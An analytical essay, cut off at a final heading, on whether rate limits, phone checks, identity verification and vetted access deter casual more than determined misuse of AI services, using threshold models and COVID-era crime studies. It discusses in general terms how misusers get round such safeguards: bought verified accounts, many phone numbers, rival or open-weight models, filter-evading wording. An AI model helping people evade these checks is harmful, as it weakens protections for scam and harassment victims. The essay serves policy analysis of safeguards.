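# Does friction such as rate limits and identity checks deter opportunistic AI misuse more than determined misuse?

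## What friction on AI systems is and which misuse it is meant to stop

Companies that offer AI systems over the internet set conditions on their use. A new user may have to give a phone number, enter card details, stay under a limit on requests or show a passport on camera. Some of these conditions serve billing or the law, and some ration scarce computing power, but the companies also say they are meant to prevent misuse such as fraud, harassment, hacking and seeking help with weapons. Friction is the general word for these conditions, and it covers any demand on a person's time, money, effort or anonymity before they can use a system, whatever they intend to do with it.

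Whether friction works depends on whom it stops. Someone who misuses an AI system on a whim may well give up when asked to fill in a form, while someone with a plan will probably fill it in or pay someone else to. If so, a safeguard can sharply cut the number of abuses and still leave most of the harm in place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people misuse a system in a month, and that 990 of them do one unit of harm each while the other ten do 500 units each. A new identity check that turns away 900 of the 990 and none of the ten cuts the number of abuses by 90 percent but the harm by only 15 percent. A check that stopped only the ten would cut the harm by 83 percent but the number of abuses by only 1 percent, a drop that would be hard to notice. Neither figure accounts for the possibility that people who were turned away did the same thing elsewhere.

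OpenAI writes in *Request Daybreak Access*, its application form for a vetted cybersecurity programme, that its extra identification measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" but that, together with other safeguards, they "meaningfully reduce the risk of harm". The risk could fall whether the identification measures deter dangerous people or just a large number of less dangerous ones.

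### Friction and content safeguards

A content safeguard acts on the content of a request. Either the model declines to answer (a refusal), or a separate program scans the exchange and blocks it (a filter). Both should stop dangerous requests and allow harmless ones, whether or not the user's identity has been verified. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes one example. Automated systems monitor traffic to certain models for suspicious hacking activity, and if the activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may limit access while it reviews what happened.

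Friction comes earlier, when nobody has asked the model anything yet, and so it falls on the honest and the dishonest alike. It also fails in a different way. Clever wording can carry a dangerous request past a filter but is no use against a demand for a passport, where the way round is somebody else's passport. (Usage varies. When OpenAI promises security professionals less "unnecessary friction", it means fewer refusals.)

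### The measures in use in late 2026

A rate limit is a cap on how many requests one account may make in a given time. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, limits use of its API, the interface through which other people's software sends requests to a model. It says in the November 2026 version of *Rate limits* that it does this "to mitigate misuse and manage capacity". Each customer has an allowance that refills continuously up to a maximum. Every request uses some of it, and requests made when it is empty return an error. A cap of 60 requests a minute may therefore work as one request a second. Anthropic also caps monthly spending, at $500 on the lowest standard tier, and a customer who reaches the cap must wait for the next month or obtain a higher limit. New customers may start below the standard limits until they have built up a history, which Anthropic describes as part of its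 fraud and abuse prevention.

The caps are high. The lowest of Anthropic's three standard schedules allows 4,000 requests a minute to Claude Opus 5.5. Under OpenAI's *Rate limits*, also as of November 2026, a customer who has bought $5 of credit can make 5,000 a minute. At that rate, a million requests take three hours and twenty minutes, if the customer has enough credit. Someone who wants only ten answers never reaches the limit, whatever the answers are about. OpenAI's example of the abuse it wants to prevent is a malicious actor who floods the service to overload it, and it advises developers to set a cap for each of their own users to guard against "automated and high-volume misuse".

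Payment requirements make users spend money and usually give up some anonymity, since a card can be traced to a name. OpenAI raises a customer's rate limits automatically as total purchases pass $5, $100 and $500, amounts that would not trouble a lawful or unlawful business. According to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, the company assigns tiers by usage history and account standing, and no deposit or purchase moves a customer up, so new customers have to wait for higher limits.

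A cap on each account does little to limit a person who can open fifty, but a phone check makes extra accounts harder to open. Anthropic requires every new Claude user to enter a code from a text message, according to *Verify your phone number*. It refuses landlines and internet-based numbers, and it lets one number verify at most three accounts. OpenAI generally doesn't require a phone check for ChatGPT, according to *What does phone verification look like?*, but developers must pass one before creating their first API key (the password that lets software use the model), and users of the coding tool Codex may have to as well. OpenAI also refuses internet-based numbers, because it associates them with more fraud and abuse, and it allows three verifications per number, according to *How many times can I use the same phone number*. At three accounts per number, a person who wants fifty accounts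 needs seventeen working mobile numbers, while an honest user spends a few minutes at most on the check.

Developers can face a stricter check. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring a government ID from organisations that wanted its advanced models (Biometric Update, *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*, 2025). According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, by October 2026 the company could also ask a business for its registered name and address, a tax or registration number, official documents and proof that the applicant may act for it. One person may verify only one account or organisation, and anyone who tries to verify more risks being blocked. OpenAI staff cannot manually override a failed result. Customers who fail keep their existing access, so the check restricts only particular models and features.

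In an identity check, which banks call know-your-customer or KYC, a person proves who they are, typically with a government document and a live photo. The August 2026 version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical document, not a scan or digital ID, and a phone with a camera for the selfie. An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the images. In June, Anthropic said the check usually took under five minutes. For most people, and certainly for a misuser, the time is a smaller burden than having their name and face linked to the account.

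Few users of either company seem to have faced this check so far. Anthropic applies it in "a few use cases". When the company added ID documents to its privacy policy in mid-2026, a spokesperson said the change concerned a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). OpenAI "occasionally" asks ordinary users for a government ID and makes no exceptions when it does, according to its page *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*.

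Some honest users may lose much more than five minutes to identity checks. In October 2026, several holders of Russian passports, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, complained that Anthropic had suspended their accounts after such checks. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported the complaints and noted that Anthropic had not confirmed nationality as the cause.

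The heaviest friction applies to the most dangerous uses of the most capable models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, in its version of 6 October 2026, is for security professionals whose legitimate work the content safeguards would otherwise interrupt. Its lowest tier, Defense Access, is open to individuals on a paid plan. They pass an identity check, describe their work and secure their accounts, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Red Team Access, for people who test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission, is open only to organisations and covers up to 75 users. Applicants must attest to background checks and company-controlled devices and supply evidence such as a testing accreditation or, for smaller firms, certified staff and a redacted report or client reference. Anthropic aims to answer these applications within two weeks, but reviews were running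 late. Specialized Access covers tests of power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews every applicant for this tier in depth with the US government and sets no target response time.

OpenAI's counterpart is Daybreak. As of November 2026, an individual could apply only for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, and needed a paid plan, a physical security key (a small device that proves a login is genuine) and then an identity check. Daybreak Red gives approved organisations access to the models built specially for cybersecurity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also looks at signals such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a parallel scheme for the life sciences, which admits organisations that give information about themselves and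 their intended use.

Vetted access goes beyond friction in the strict sense, because a reviewer also chooses among the people who were willing to apply. Anthropic weighs the nature of an applicant's work and the risk that someone will divert the capabilities, and it is more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Approved users get looser content safeguards, but OpenAI warns its approved users that they may still meet refusals and blocks. If misuse among vetted users were rare, it would be hard to tell whether the paperwork had deterred misusers, the reviewers had rejected them, or the remaining safeguards had stopped them.

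### Opportunistic and determined misuse

Opportunistic misuse is misuse by people who act because it is easy at that moment and who would put little effort or money into it. For example, a man who has quarrelled with a café owner might get a free chatbot to write fake reviews, but he probably wouldn't bother if he had to find his passport first. Determined misuse is misuse by people with a fixed aim, such as organised scammers, who will spend time, money or skill to get past an obstacle. People who live from fraud have a strong reason to replace a closed account the same day. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Their activities included scams, hacking and covert influence campaigns.

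Whether misuse is determined is a separate question from whether it is serious, professional or high-volume. Criminologists distinguish instrumental crime, which people commit to gain something (theft, robbery), from expressive crime, which arises from emotion or conflict (most assaults). Offences also differ in how much harm they do, and misuse of an AI system differs in how many requests it takes. The invented cases below combine these four distinctions in different ways.

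| Case | Determination | Motive | Harm | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three fake reviews after a quarrel | Opportunistic | Expressive | Minor | Few |
| A trader who generates thousands of fake product reviews for as long as it is free | Opportunistic | Instrumental | Minor | Many |
| A person in a rage who asks how to poison a relative | Opportunistic | Expressive | Serious | Few |
| A student who pays every month for essays to hand in as their own | Determined | Instrumental | Minor | Few |
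| A professional fraud ring | Determined | Instrumental | Serious | Many |
| A former partner who keeps up a campaign of harassment for months | Determined | Expressive | Serious | Many |
| A person who wants one dangerous answer about a weapon | Determined | Either | Serious | Few |

The case for friction is strongest with the enraged relative, because the act is serious and the impulse may pass, so even a short delay could prevent a great deal of harm. Rate limits would do little to stop the person who wants one answer about a weapon, since a single request fits under any cap. An identity check might still deter that person, who has more to fear from being identified than the café owner's enemy does.

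The distinctions also affect how findings from criminology apply to AI misuse. A 2020 study of Los Angeles found that social distancing reduced instrumental and less serious crimes but did not significantly change serious ones. The study sorted offences by type, not by how determined the offender was. A professional thief who plans ahead is determined, but the crime is still instrumental because it is committed for gain. The drop in thefts could therefore have come from casual shoplifters or from professionals. Only a drop among casual shoplifters would support the idea that friction stops casual misusers of AI and lets determined ones through.

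### Where the abuse goes, and what would have happened anyway

Displacement occurs when people respond to a blocked offence by committing it at another place or time, against another target, or by another method, or by committing a different kind of offence. Diffusion of benefits is the opposite, a fall in offences where the measure did not apply. A person whom one AI company turns away can try a competitor, buy an account that somebody else has already verified, or download an open-weight model, whose files anybody can run without the developer's account system. In each case the first company records less misuse. Diffusion might occur when a would-be scammer hears that one company checks IDs, assumes that they all do, and drops the idea.

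Any claim that a measure worked also rests on a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without it. Say a company closes 1,000 abusive accounts in May, adds a phone check, and closes 600 in June. The check prevented 400 cases only if June would otherwise have brought 1,000. If abuse was already falling and June would have brought 700 anyway, the check prevented 100. A check can also work without closures falling. If the number of users is rising fast and June would otherwise have brought 1,500 cases, then 1,000 closures in both months would mean the check prevented 500. Researchers can't observe June without the check, so they have to estimate it from the earlier trend or from a similar service that changed nothing, and they can be no surer of the effect than of that estimate.

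## Why an added cost would stop some misusers and not others

People put up with an obstacle when what they want is worth the trouble and nothing easier would do as well. Criminologists have developed three related theories from this idea, which help explain why a modest obstacle might stop one misuser of an AI system and not another. However, the criminologists who developed them doubt that determined offenders ignore obstacles.

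### Three theories of criminal opportunity

The rational choice perspective treats crime as something people do on purpose, to get money, status, sex or excitement. It draws on economic theories of crime, but Clarke (1997), in *Situational Crime Prevention*, objects that those theories assume careful calculation, while much crime is opportunistic and reckless. Felson and Clarke (1998), in *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, describe an offender who thinks before acting, "even if only for a moment", with little time and poor information. Such a person gives more weight to the chance of being stopped on the spot than to a punishment that may come later. If AI misusers think the same way, having to show a passport at sign-up should deter them more than the prospect of a court case next year.

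Clarke also separates the decision to take up a kind of crime, which may take months, from the decision to commit a particular offence, which is often quick and depends on immediate circumstances. Friction acts most directly on the second decision. Someone who makes a living from fraud has already made the first, and may accept a phone check as a routine part of the work.

Routine activity theory, which Cohen and Felson introduced in 1979, concerns the circumstances of a crime more than the criminal. A predatory crime needs a likely offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian. The guardian can be anyone whose presence would deter the offender, and is more often a neighbour than a police officer. Crime can therefore rise even if the number of people inclined to commit it does not. Felson and Clarke explain the rise in burglary in the 1960s and 1970s partly with the finding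 that the best predictor of a year's burglary rate was the weight of the smallest television on sale.

Clarke proposed adding "crime facilitators" to the list, meaning tools such as cars, credit cards and weapons. In an AI-assisted scam, the target is the person who receives the message and the AI system is a facilitator. An identity check on an AI account, like a licence check in a gun shop, restricts who gets the tool. It doesn't protect the target from anyone who gets a similar tool elsewhere.

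Situational crime prevention puts these ideas into practice. Clarke defines it as changing the immediate environment to make highly specific forms of crime harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable. One case in the book resembles an identity check. When telephone customers in New Jersey could get Caller-ID, which displays the caller's number, obscene and annoying calls fell by about 25 percent. Caller-ID threatened callers' anonymity without making calls any harder to place.

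Clarke argues that such measures work on more than opportunists, because even enraged or determined offenders take some account of risk and difficulty. Few people hijack an aircraft on impulse, yet hijackings fell from about 70 a year to about 15 after airports began to screen baggage and passengers in the early 1970s. Felson and Clarke give an example from outside crime, which suggests that a strong motive does not guarantee that a person will find another way. Between 1958 and 1975, as less poisonous fuel replaced the old household gas in England and Wales, yearly suicides by gas fell from 2,637 to 23. Suicides by other methods rose by about 1,000, but the total still fell from 5,298 to 3,693, even though suicide was generally increasing elsewhere in Europe.

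Where the stakes are high, however, Clarke expects offenders to test new defences and sometimes beat them. Car thieves defeated early steering locks with slide hammers, and fraudsters in France could disable the chip in a credit card by stamping on the card. A measure that stops determined offenders at first may therefore stop working within a few years.

### A threshold model

A simple model captures the part of these theories that matters most for friction. A person misuses a system if

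B − F > A

where B is the benefit they expect from the misuse, F is what the friction costs them, and A is the value of their best alternative. The alternative may be another AI system, another method or dropping the idea. It is convenient to put all three in dollars, so that the cost of showing a passport is the smallest payment for which the person would willingly show it. The person then goes ahead as long as F is smaller than B − A. That difference is their margin, the most friction they will put up with.

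Clarke and his colleague Derek Cornish used decision diagrams instead of equations for the rational choice perspective, partly because economic models of crime tend to need data that nobody has. Nobody has the data for AI misuse either, so the dollar figures below are invented. But we can still use the model to work out which misusers would give up first and why.

Friction first stops the misusers with the smallest margins, meaning the least to gain after their existing costs. Take three misusers with margins of $2, $30 and $5,000. A check that costs each of them $10 stops the first, and one that costs $50 stops the first two. Few honest customers would tolerate a check costly enough to stop the third. It is close to true by definition that friction deters opportunistic misuse more, because the term means misuse in which people would invest little. The open questions are how many misusers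 have small margins and how much of the harm they cause.

The ordering also assumes that friction burdens everyone equally, which is reasonable for a five-minute form but not for an identity check. Suppose someone planning a serious crime sees a 10 percent chance that the check will lead the police to them, and would pay $50,000 to avoid being found. If they weigh the risk in proportion, the check is as bad for them as losing $5,000 plus five minutes. A prankster with little to hide loses only the five minutes. An identity check could therefore stop the person planning the crime but not the prankster, even if the prankster has the smaller margin.

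Any workaround limits how much an identity check can deter the people able to use it. If a dealer sells verified accounts for $30, anyone who knows the dealer and trusts the accounts can avoid the check for roughly $30, however much they fear showing their own face. Determined misusers are more likely to look for such a dealer, so the exposure that ought to deter them most may be what they can most easily pay to avoid.

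When someone tries to misuse AI in anger, a delay can deter them by reducing the benefit B rather than by adding to the cost F. If their anger fades while they look for a passport, B shrinks, and they may give up even though the identity check takes almost no effort.

A one-time cost is smaller per act for people who spread it over many acts. Suppose a phone check costs $5 in time and bother. Someone who wants a single fake review pays the full $5 for it, while a scammer who sends 10,000 messages from one account pays a twentieth of a cent per message. This is a serious weakness of one-time checks, because they are hardest on the people who do the least. The company can recover some of the effect by closing abusive accounts. If it closes the scammer's account after every 1,000 messages, the scammer has to pass the check ten times and the cost rises to half a cent per message, provided that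 a replacement account is not much cheaper than the first.

A single act can also be worth a great deal. Someone who wants one answer about a weapon can't spread the cost over many acts, but may have a margin of thousands of dollars. That makes them more like the scammer than the writer of one fake review.

Friction may send a misuser who has a good alternative to another system without stopping the misuse. For example, suppose a misuser expects to gain $100 from using one company's system and $95 from using a rival's. A check that costs the misuser $6 exceeds the $5 difference, so they switch to the rival. The first company records a success, but the misuser loses only $5 and the victim is no better off. Another misuser who also expects to gain $100, but whose only alternative is to drop the idea, would tolerate a check that costs nearly $100. Friction may therefore look most effective in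 a company's records when misusers can most easily go elsewhere.

As Clarke (1980) describes in *Situational crime prevention*, critics of situational prevention used to assume that physical measures merely suppress an impulse to offend, which then always comes out on another occasion, perhaps in a more harmful form. In the model, this assumes that every offender always has another crime available that is almost as good as the blocked one. Clarke instead looked at the choices offenders make. If the alternatives are poor, an offender may settle for smaller gains or offend less often.

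How good an alternative is depends on the offence and the person. In *Understanding Crime Displacement*, Cornish and Clarke (1987) developed the idea of "choice-structuring properties", which are features of an offence that attract some offenders and put off others, such as its payoff and the skill it demands. A person who can talk a chatbot into writing a convincing email may have no idea how to set up an open-weight model. *Step 12* of the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's manual for crime analysts advises looking for the easiest changes an offender could make, because offenders usually switch to something similar. For most AI misusers, the easiest change is probably a rival company's free chatbot, followed by a bought account or an open-weight model. Evaluations of measures against ordinary crime have usually found that displacement is partial.

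Displacement also matters less if the displaced act does less damage. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* distinguishes "benign" displacement, such as a shift from robbery to petty theft, from "malign" displacement, which makes matters worse. A misuser who moves from a leading AI model to a much weaker one may do less harm, but one who moves to a model with no content safeguards, on a computer that nobody monitors, may do more.

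### What a rate limit does

Under a rate limit, the more someone uses a model, the more accounts they need. With a hypothetical cap of 100 requests a day, which is far below the thousands a minute that paying developers can make, a person who wants one answer needs one account, while a scam that sends 50,000 messages a day, with one request for each, needs 500. Anthropic allows three accounts per phone number, so the scam would also need 167 phone numbers.

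If an account costs $1 to open, the scammer pays $500 for 500 accounts. That comes to a cent per message if the accounts last a day, and a thirtieth of a cent if they last 30 days. If accounts are free, the scammer pays nothing to get around the cap and only has to switch between accounts, unless the company can detect linked accounts.

The cap affects people according to how much they use the system, whatever their purpose. A hospital group that writes 50,000 appointment letters a day reaches it just as the scammer does, though the hospitals can openly ask for a higher limit. Among the misusers in the earlier table, the trader posting fake product reviews will probably stop at the hundredth because opening more accounts is a bother, while the student with the essays will never notice the cap. The trader is opportunistic and the student is determined, so the cap does stop the opportunist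 here, but only because the trader wanted more output. If the student wanted thousands of essays and the trader wanted three reviews, the result would be reversed.

Scammers can also make do with fewer requests. They need 50 accounts if they ask for ten messages at a time, but only a single request if they ask for one good message and send 50,000 copies with mailing software, although spam filters catch identical messages more easily. Rate limits should hinder scammers most when every message has to be different, as in a scam that keeps up thousands of personal conversations for weeks.

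A cap can reduce misuse even if no one gives up. Felson and Clarke point out that a shop where stealing is easy increases theft both by tempting more people to steal and by letting each thief steal more efficiently. Under the hypothetical cap, a scammer who can manage only 50 accounts can keep operating, but sends 5,000 messages a day instead of 50,000.

### Fewer acts and less harm

The gap between the fall in misuse and the fall in harm depends on the assumptions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that opportunists commit 50,000 acts of misuse, each doing one unit of harm, and determined misusers commit 10,000, each doing ten. That makes 60,000 acts and 150,000 units of harm. A check that stops 90 percent of the opportunistic acts and 5 percent of the determined ones leaves 5,000 and 9,500. The number of acts falls by 76 percent, to 14,500, but the harm falls by only 33 percent, to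 100,000.

The gap arises because opportunists commit five-sixths of the acts but do only a third of the harm. A check that stopped all of them and nobody else would therefore cut the harm by only a third. The result depends heavily on how much more harmful a determined act is than an opportunistic one. Only that assumption varies in the table, so the number of acts falls by 76 percent in every row.

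| Harm per determined act | Total harm before | Total harm after | Fall in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 60,000 | 14,500 | 76% |
| 10 units | 150,000 | 100,000 | 33% |
| 100 units | 1,050,000 | 955,000 | 9% |

The first row may be roughly accurate for spam, where one message does about as much damage as another, and in that case the number of abuses is a fair measure of the harm. The last row could greatly understate the harm from biological weapons.

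The reduction in harm also depends on the share of determined acts that the check stops. With ten units of harm per determined act, suppose the check stopped 30 percent of those acts instead of 5. Harm would then fall by half instead of a third, but the number of acts would fall by 80 percent instead of 76, so a company that only counted acts would hardly notice the improvement. Displacement would make the check less effective. In the original example, if half of all the blocked acts took place on other services and did the same damage there, overall harm would fall by 17 percent, although the company would still measure a fall of 33 percent on its own service.

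### Honest users who give up

Friction also turns away people who mean no harm. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, because nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones. They suggest that decision-makers use two ratios to assess a restriction.

The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. Each total is the number of acts multiplied by the average harm or benefit per act. The Targetedness Ratio measures how much harder the restriction falls on misuse than on legitimate use. Its first part is the share of misuses caught divided by the share of legitimate uses caught by mistake. Its second part is the restriction's average effect on the misuses it catches divided by its average effect on the legitimate uses it catches. Multiplying the Value Ratio by the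 Targetedness Ratio gives the harm prevented for each unit of benefit lost, so a result above 1 favours the restriction.

A good content filter scores well on the first part of the Targetedness Ratio because it catches many bad requests and few good ones. A check that every user must pass applies equally to misusers and honest users, so the first part always equals 1. The case for such a check then depends entirely on the second part. Misusers must give up more readily than honest users, or the check must at least reduce harm by a larger percentage than it reduces benefit.

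How much larger depends on the Value Ratio. Suppose that legitimate use of the system in the example above is worth 1,000,000 units, that misuse would do 150,000 units of harm without the check, and that the check prevents 50,000 units of that harm. If the check drives away 2 percent of legitimate use, 20,000 units of value are lost and the check is well worth having. At 5 percent the loss equals the harm prevented, and at 10 percent it is twice as large.

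Anderljung and Hazell warn that restrictions may reduce use more than misuse. Under the threshold model, friction could have this effect because many honest users have small margins. Someone who wants a recipe or a politer email gains little from a chatbot, whereas a professional scammer may gain hundreds of dollars a day. A phone check could therefore turn away many honest beginners and very few scammers. On the other hand, honest people have less to fear from giving their names, and a firm that has built its business on a model also has a large margin. Only measurement can show which effect is larger, and the answer probably differs between a phone check and a passport check.

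The loss can also affect people who never tried to use the system. Anderljung and Hazell point out that if academics lose access to leading models, society becomes less able to examine what those models can do.

Anderljung and Hazell consider restrictions on capabilities justified when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and the restriction can be narrow. That supports putting the heaviest friction only on the most dangerous abilities, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their vetted programmes for cybersecurity. Most honest users never need those abilities, so they lose nothing, and each misuse that vetting prevents could have been very harmful. Anderljung and Hazell also see value in making it possible to trace an AI system's output to a user. Even if an identity check deterred nobody, it might help the police find the culprit, unless the account was in someone else's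 name.

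## Crime during the COVID-19 lockdowns

Within days, the lockdowns of spring 2020 made many crimes harder to commit, and police records show which ones fell. If obstacles deter casual offenders but not determined ones, casual crimes should have fallen much more than strongly motivated ones. Findings from Los Angeles appeared to fit that idea and prompted the suggestion that friction might affect AI misuse in the same way.

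### The Los Angeles study

Campedelli, Aziani and Favarin (2020), in *Exploring the Immediate Effects of COVID-19 Containment Policies on Crime*, used 732,867 Los Angeles police crime reports from January 2017 to 28 March 2020. Five of the nine kinds of offence they selected were mainly instrumental: shoplifting, other theft, robbery, burglary and vehicle theft. The other four were more expressive: battery (simple assault), assault with a deadly weapon, assault on an intimate partner, and homicide.

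Los Angeles County declared a health emergency on 4 March and advised people to limit their contact with others. It banned events of fifty or more people on 16 March, and California ordered everyone to stay at home on 19 March. The study measured crime over two windows, 4 to 16 March and 4 to 28 March. The stay-at-home order covered only the last ten days of the longer window.

Since the pandemic left no normal city to compare with Los Angeles, the authors had to work out from the past what March would have looked like without it. They used a Bayesian structural time-series model. In its simpler version, the model treats each day's count as a sum:

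crimes today = underlying level + day-of-week effect + noise

The underlying level drifts by a small random step each day. The model estimates these parts from the days before 4 March, then simulates the following days 1,000 times, assuming the earlier pattern continued. The simulations give a forecast, which serves as the counterfactual, and a measure of its uncertainty. The estimated effect is the difference between the recorded and forecast number of crimes, as a percentage of the forecast. A second version also accounts for temperature and public holidays, which influence crime but which the restrictions could not change.

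For shoplifting, the simpler version forecast 462 cases between 4 and 28 March, but the police recorded 320, or 31 percent fewer. By 16 March, they had recorded 189 cases against a forecast of 220. Most of the shortfall came in the last twelve days, when they recorded 131 cases against a forecast of 242, which is 46 percent below the forecast.

The table gives the simpler version's estimates for 4 to 28 March. Where the 95 percent interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no change.

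| Offence | Type | Average per day since 2017 | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoplifting | Instrumental | 18.0 | −31% | −42% to −20% |
| Theft | Instrumental | 61.7 | −24% | −31% to −17% |
| Robbery | Instrumental | 24.2 | −21% | −33% to −9% |
| Burglary | Instrumental | 38.7 | −5% | −15% to +5.5% |
| Vehicle theft | Instrumental | 46.7 | +1.5% | −6.5% to +9.6% |
| Battery | Expressive | 52.2 | −11% | −21% to −1% |
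| Assault with a deadly weapon | Expressive | 29.4 | −11% | −23% to +2.8% |
| Intimate partner assault | Expressive | 41.6 | −0.3% | −11% to +11% |
| Homicide | Expressive | 0.7 | −28% | −79% to +25% |
| All recorded crime | | 619 | −15% | −18% to −11% |

(The paper prints the upper limit for intimate partner assault as −11%, which must be a slip.)

Campedelli and colleagues conclude that the restrictions had "a stronger impact on more instrumental crimes" than on expressive ones, and seemed to affect serious offences less. Their explanation is that opportunity matters most in minor offences, while strong motivation and low self-control matter more in serious ones. This resembles the idea that friction stops only opportunists, but it compares minor and serious crimes rather than opportunistic and determined offenders.

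### How well the numbers fit the conclusion

Three of the five instrumental crimes fell clearly, but burglary barely changed and vehicle theft, if anything, rose slightly. The authors acknowledge that these offences "fall outside this reasoning and possibly nullify it". They suggest that burglary figures may combine two opposite changes, with fewer break-ins at occupied homes and more at empty businesses. Car owners who stay indoors may do little to guard a car on the street, although thieves also have less need of a car when they have nowhere to go.

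Robbery doesn't fit the part of the conclusion about seriousness, because it fell by 21 percent even though it involves violence or the threat of it. The drop was already 24 percent in the first window, when the county was still mostly giving advice, and it didn't grow once the rules became strict. People may have stayed home because they feared infection, before they were ordered to.

The paper counts battery as affected by lockdown but not assault with a deadly weapon, although the estimated change is −11 percent for both. The estimated probability of a real effect is 98 percent for battery, which is above the paper's significance threshold, and 94 percent for armed assault, which is below it. When the model includes temperature and holidays, the estimates are −7.6 percent for battery and −6.3 percent for armed assault. These results are not good evidence that lockdown reduced battery but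 not armed assault.

Homicide is the most serious crime on the list, and its estimated fall is larger than theft's, but the paper treats it as unchanged because the interval is so wide. At 0.72 a day, Los Angeles would normally have about 18 homicides in 25 days, so a 28 percent fall means five fewer. A count of 18 can easily vary by four in either direction by chance. The model could have detected a change in homicide only if the number fell by about half, whereas a fall of about 7 percent was enough for theft, with more than 1,500 cases expected. The lack of a significant result therefore doesn't show that homicide was unaffected, and lockdown might have cut it by more than theft or not at all.

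Instrumental crime fell by about 14 percent and expressive crime by 7 to 8 percent, according to a rough calculation that weights each estimate by the offence's average daily count. When the model includes temperature and holidays, the falls are about 15 and 4 percent. But intimate partner assault makes up a third of the expressive total, and lockdown kept couples together for longer. Excluding these assaults, expressive crime fell by 11 percent in the simpler model and 7 percent in the other. Instrumental crime still fell more, but this gap is much smaller than the variation among instrumental crimes, which ranged from a 31 percent fall to a slight rise.

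Where a crime usually happens seems to explain more of the change during lockdown than why people commit it. Los Angeles suddenly had fewer open shops to steal from and fewer people in the street to rob or pickpocket. The opportunities for car crime and partner violence remained.

Police behaviour may have exaggerated the fall in minor crime. The study cites anecdotal reports that police had instructions to make fewer low-level arrests to avoid crowding the jails, which could have lowered the shoplifting figures in particular. It also notes that victims are especially likely to report homicides, armed assaults, burglaries and car thefts, so a drop in reporting probably didn't hide a rise in those crimes. Victims are less likely to report petty theft, so part of its fall could be a fall in reporting.

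Crosstown's *What happened with crime during COVID-19?* (2020) reports that assaults in Los Angeles dipped when the shutdown began, then gradually rose almost to the previous year's level. The city had 40 homicides in July, the most in any month for at least a decade and nearly twice the average rate in the earlier data. Unemployment and unrest could have contributed by then, so the July figure does not isolate the effect of the restrictions. It does show that 25 days of data from March are a poor guide to the longer run.

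### Twenty-seven cities

Crime fell by 37 percent overall during stay-at-home restrictions in 27 cities across 23 countries, according to *A global analysis of the impact of COVID-19 stay-at-home restrictions* (Nivette, Zahnow and colleagues, 2021). The study used daily police figures to estimate how much each type of crime changed in each city while stay-at-home rules or recommendations applied, allowing for season, temperature and earlier trends. It then pooled the more than 100 estimates, which can reveal changes too small to detect in a single city.

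The study also tested whether crime fell further in cities with stricter rules, scoring each city's rules from 0 (none) to 3 (nobody may leave home, with minimal exceptions). The last column of the table shows which crimes had a statistically significant link with strictness.

| Crime | Cities | Average change | 95% interval | Larger fall under stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 16 | −47% | −58% to −34% | Yes |
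| Robbery | 24 | −46% | −55% to −36% | Yes |
| Vehicle theft | 20 | −39% | −51% to −25% | Yes |
| Assault | 23 | −35% | −44% to −24% | Unclear |
| Burglary | 20 | −28% | −39% to −15% | Yes |
| Homicide | 21 | −14% | −26% to −1% | Unclear |

The changes in crime varied widely around these averages. Recorded thefts fell from 385 a day to 38 in Barcelona, but only slightly in Malmö and Stockholm, where staying at home was mostly voluntary. Burglary fell by 84 percent in Lima and rose by 38 percent in San Francisco. Vehicle theft fell substantially on average, but it hardly changed in Los Angeles, and eight cities had no significant change.

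The Los Angeles pattern holds only in part. Theft and robbery, which people mostly commit for gain and often in public places, fell the most, and homicide fell the least. But the broader distinctions between instrumental and expressive crime, and between minor and serious crime, don't hold up. Assault, which is mostly expressive, fell by more than burglary, which is instrumental. Robbery fell as much as theft, although it is far more serious. Only homicide supports the claim that serious crime persisted despite the restrictions, and it probably fell a little too.

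Homicide may have fallen less than other crimes for reasons unrelated to how determined killers are. Nivette and colleagues point out that many homicides happen at home, where lockdown did not keep people apart. Others arise from organised crime and gang conflicts, which may depend less on the public's daily movements. But the only cities in the study where homicide fell significantly were Lima, Cali and Rio de Janeiro, where gang members commit a large share of homicides. Nivette and colleagues suggest that criminal groups there may have imposed their own curfews.

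If obstacles deterred serious crime much less than casual crime, stricter lockdown rules should have reduced theft a lot and homicide hardly at all. The estimated link with strictness was strongest for robbery, at −0.40, and weaker for homicide, at −0.26, and assault, at −0.25 (a more negative number means that crime fell further where rules were stricter). The margins of error are wide enough that the true values may not differ, and the study reports "few systematic differences" between crimes in how they responded to strictness, which it describes as surprising. This is only weak evidence against the idea that casual crime is much easier to deter, because the homicide estimate is too imprecise to rule out a smaller response.

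Some local studies also found falls in serious crime. Malpede and Shayegh (2022), in *Staying home saves lives, really!*, found that theft and homicide dropped sharply in San Francisco, while domestic violence and weapon possession offences did not change. San Francisco's homicide figures warrant at least as much caution as those for Los Angeles, which has more than four times the population. *The impact of the COVID-19, social distancing, and movement restrictions on crime* reports significant falls in robbery, sexual assault and non-domestic assault in New South Wales.

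A later review, *COVID-19, new challenges to human safety* (Aikebaier, 2024), drew on 94 publications about the pandemic's effects on mental health, families and crime. Most of the evidence showed an overall fall in crime, but gun violence in the United States in 2020–2021 was 30 percent above its earlier level, and arrests for drug trafficking in Bangladesh were 75 percent higher than expected. The review did not select studies by quality, and arrests partly reflect police decisions, so these figures mainly show that the fall was not universal.

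### Gangs, cartels and planned crime

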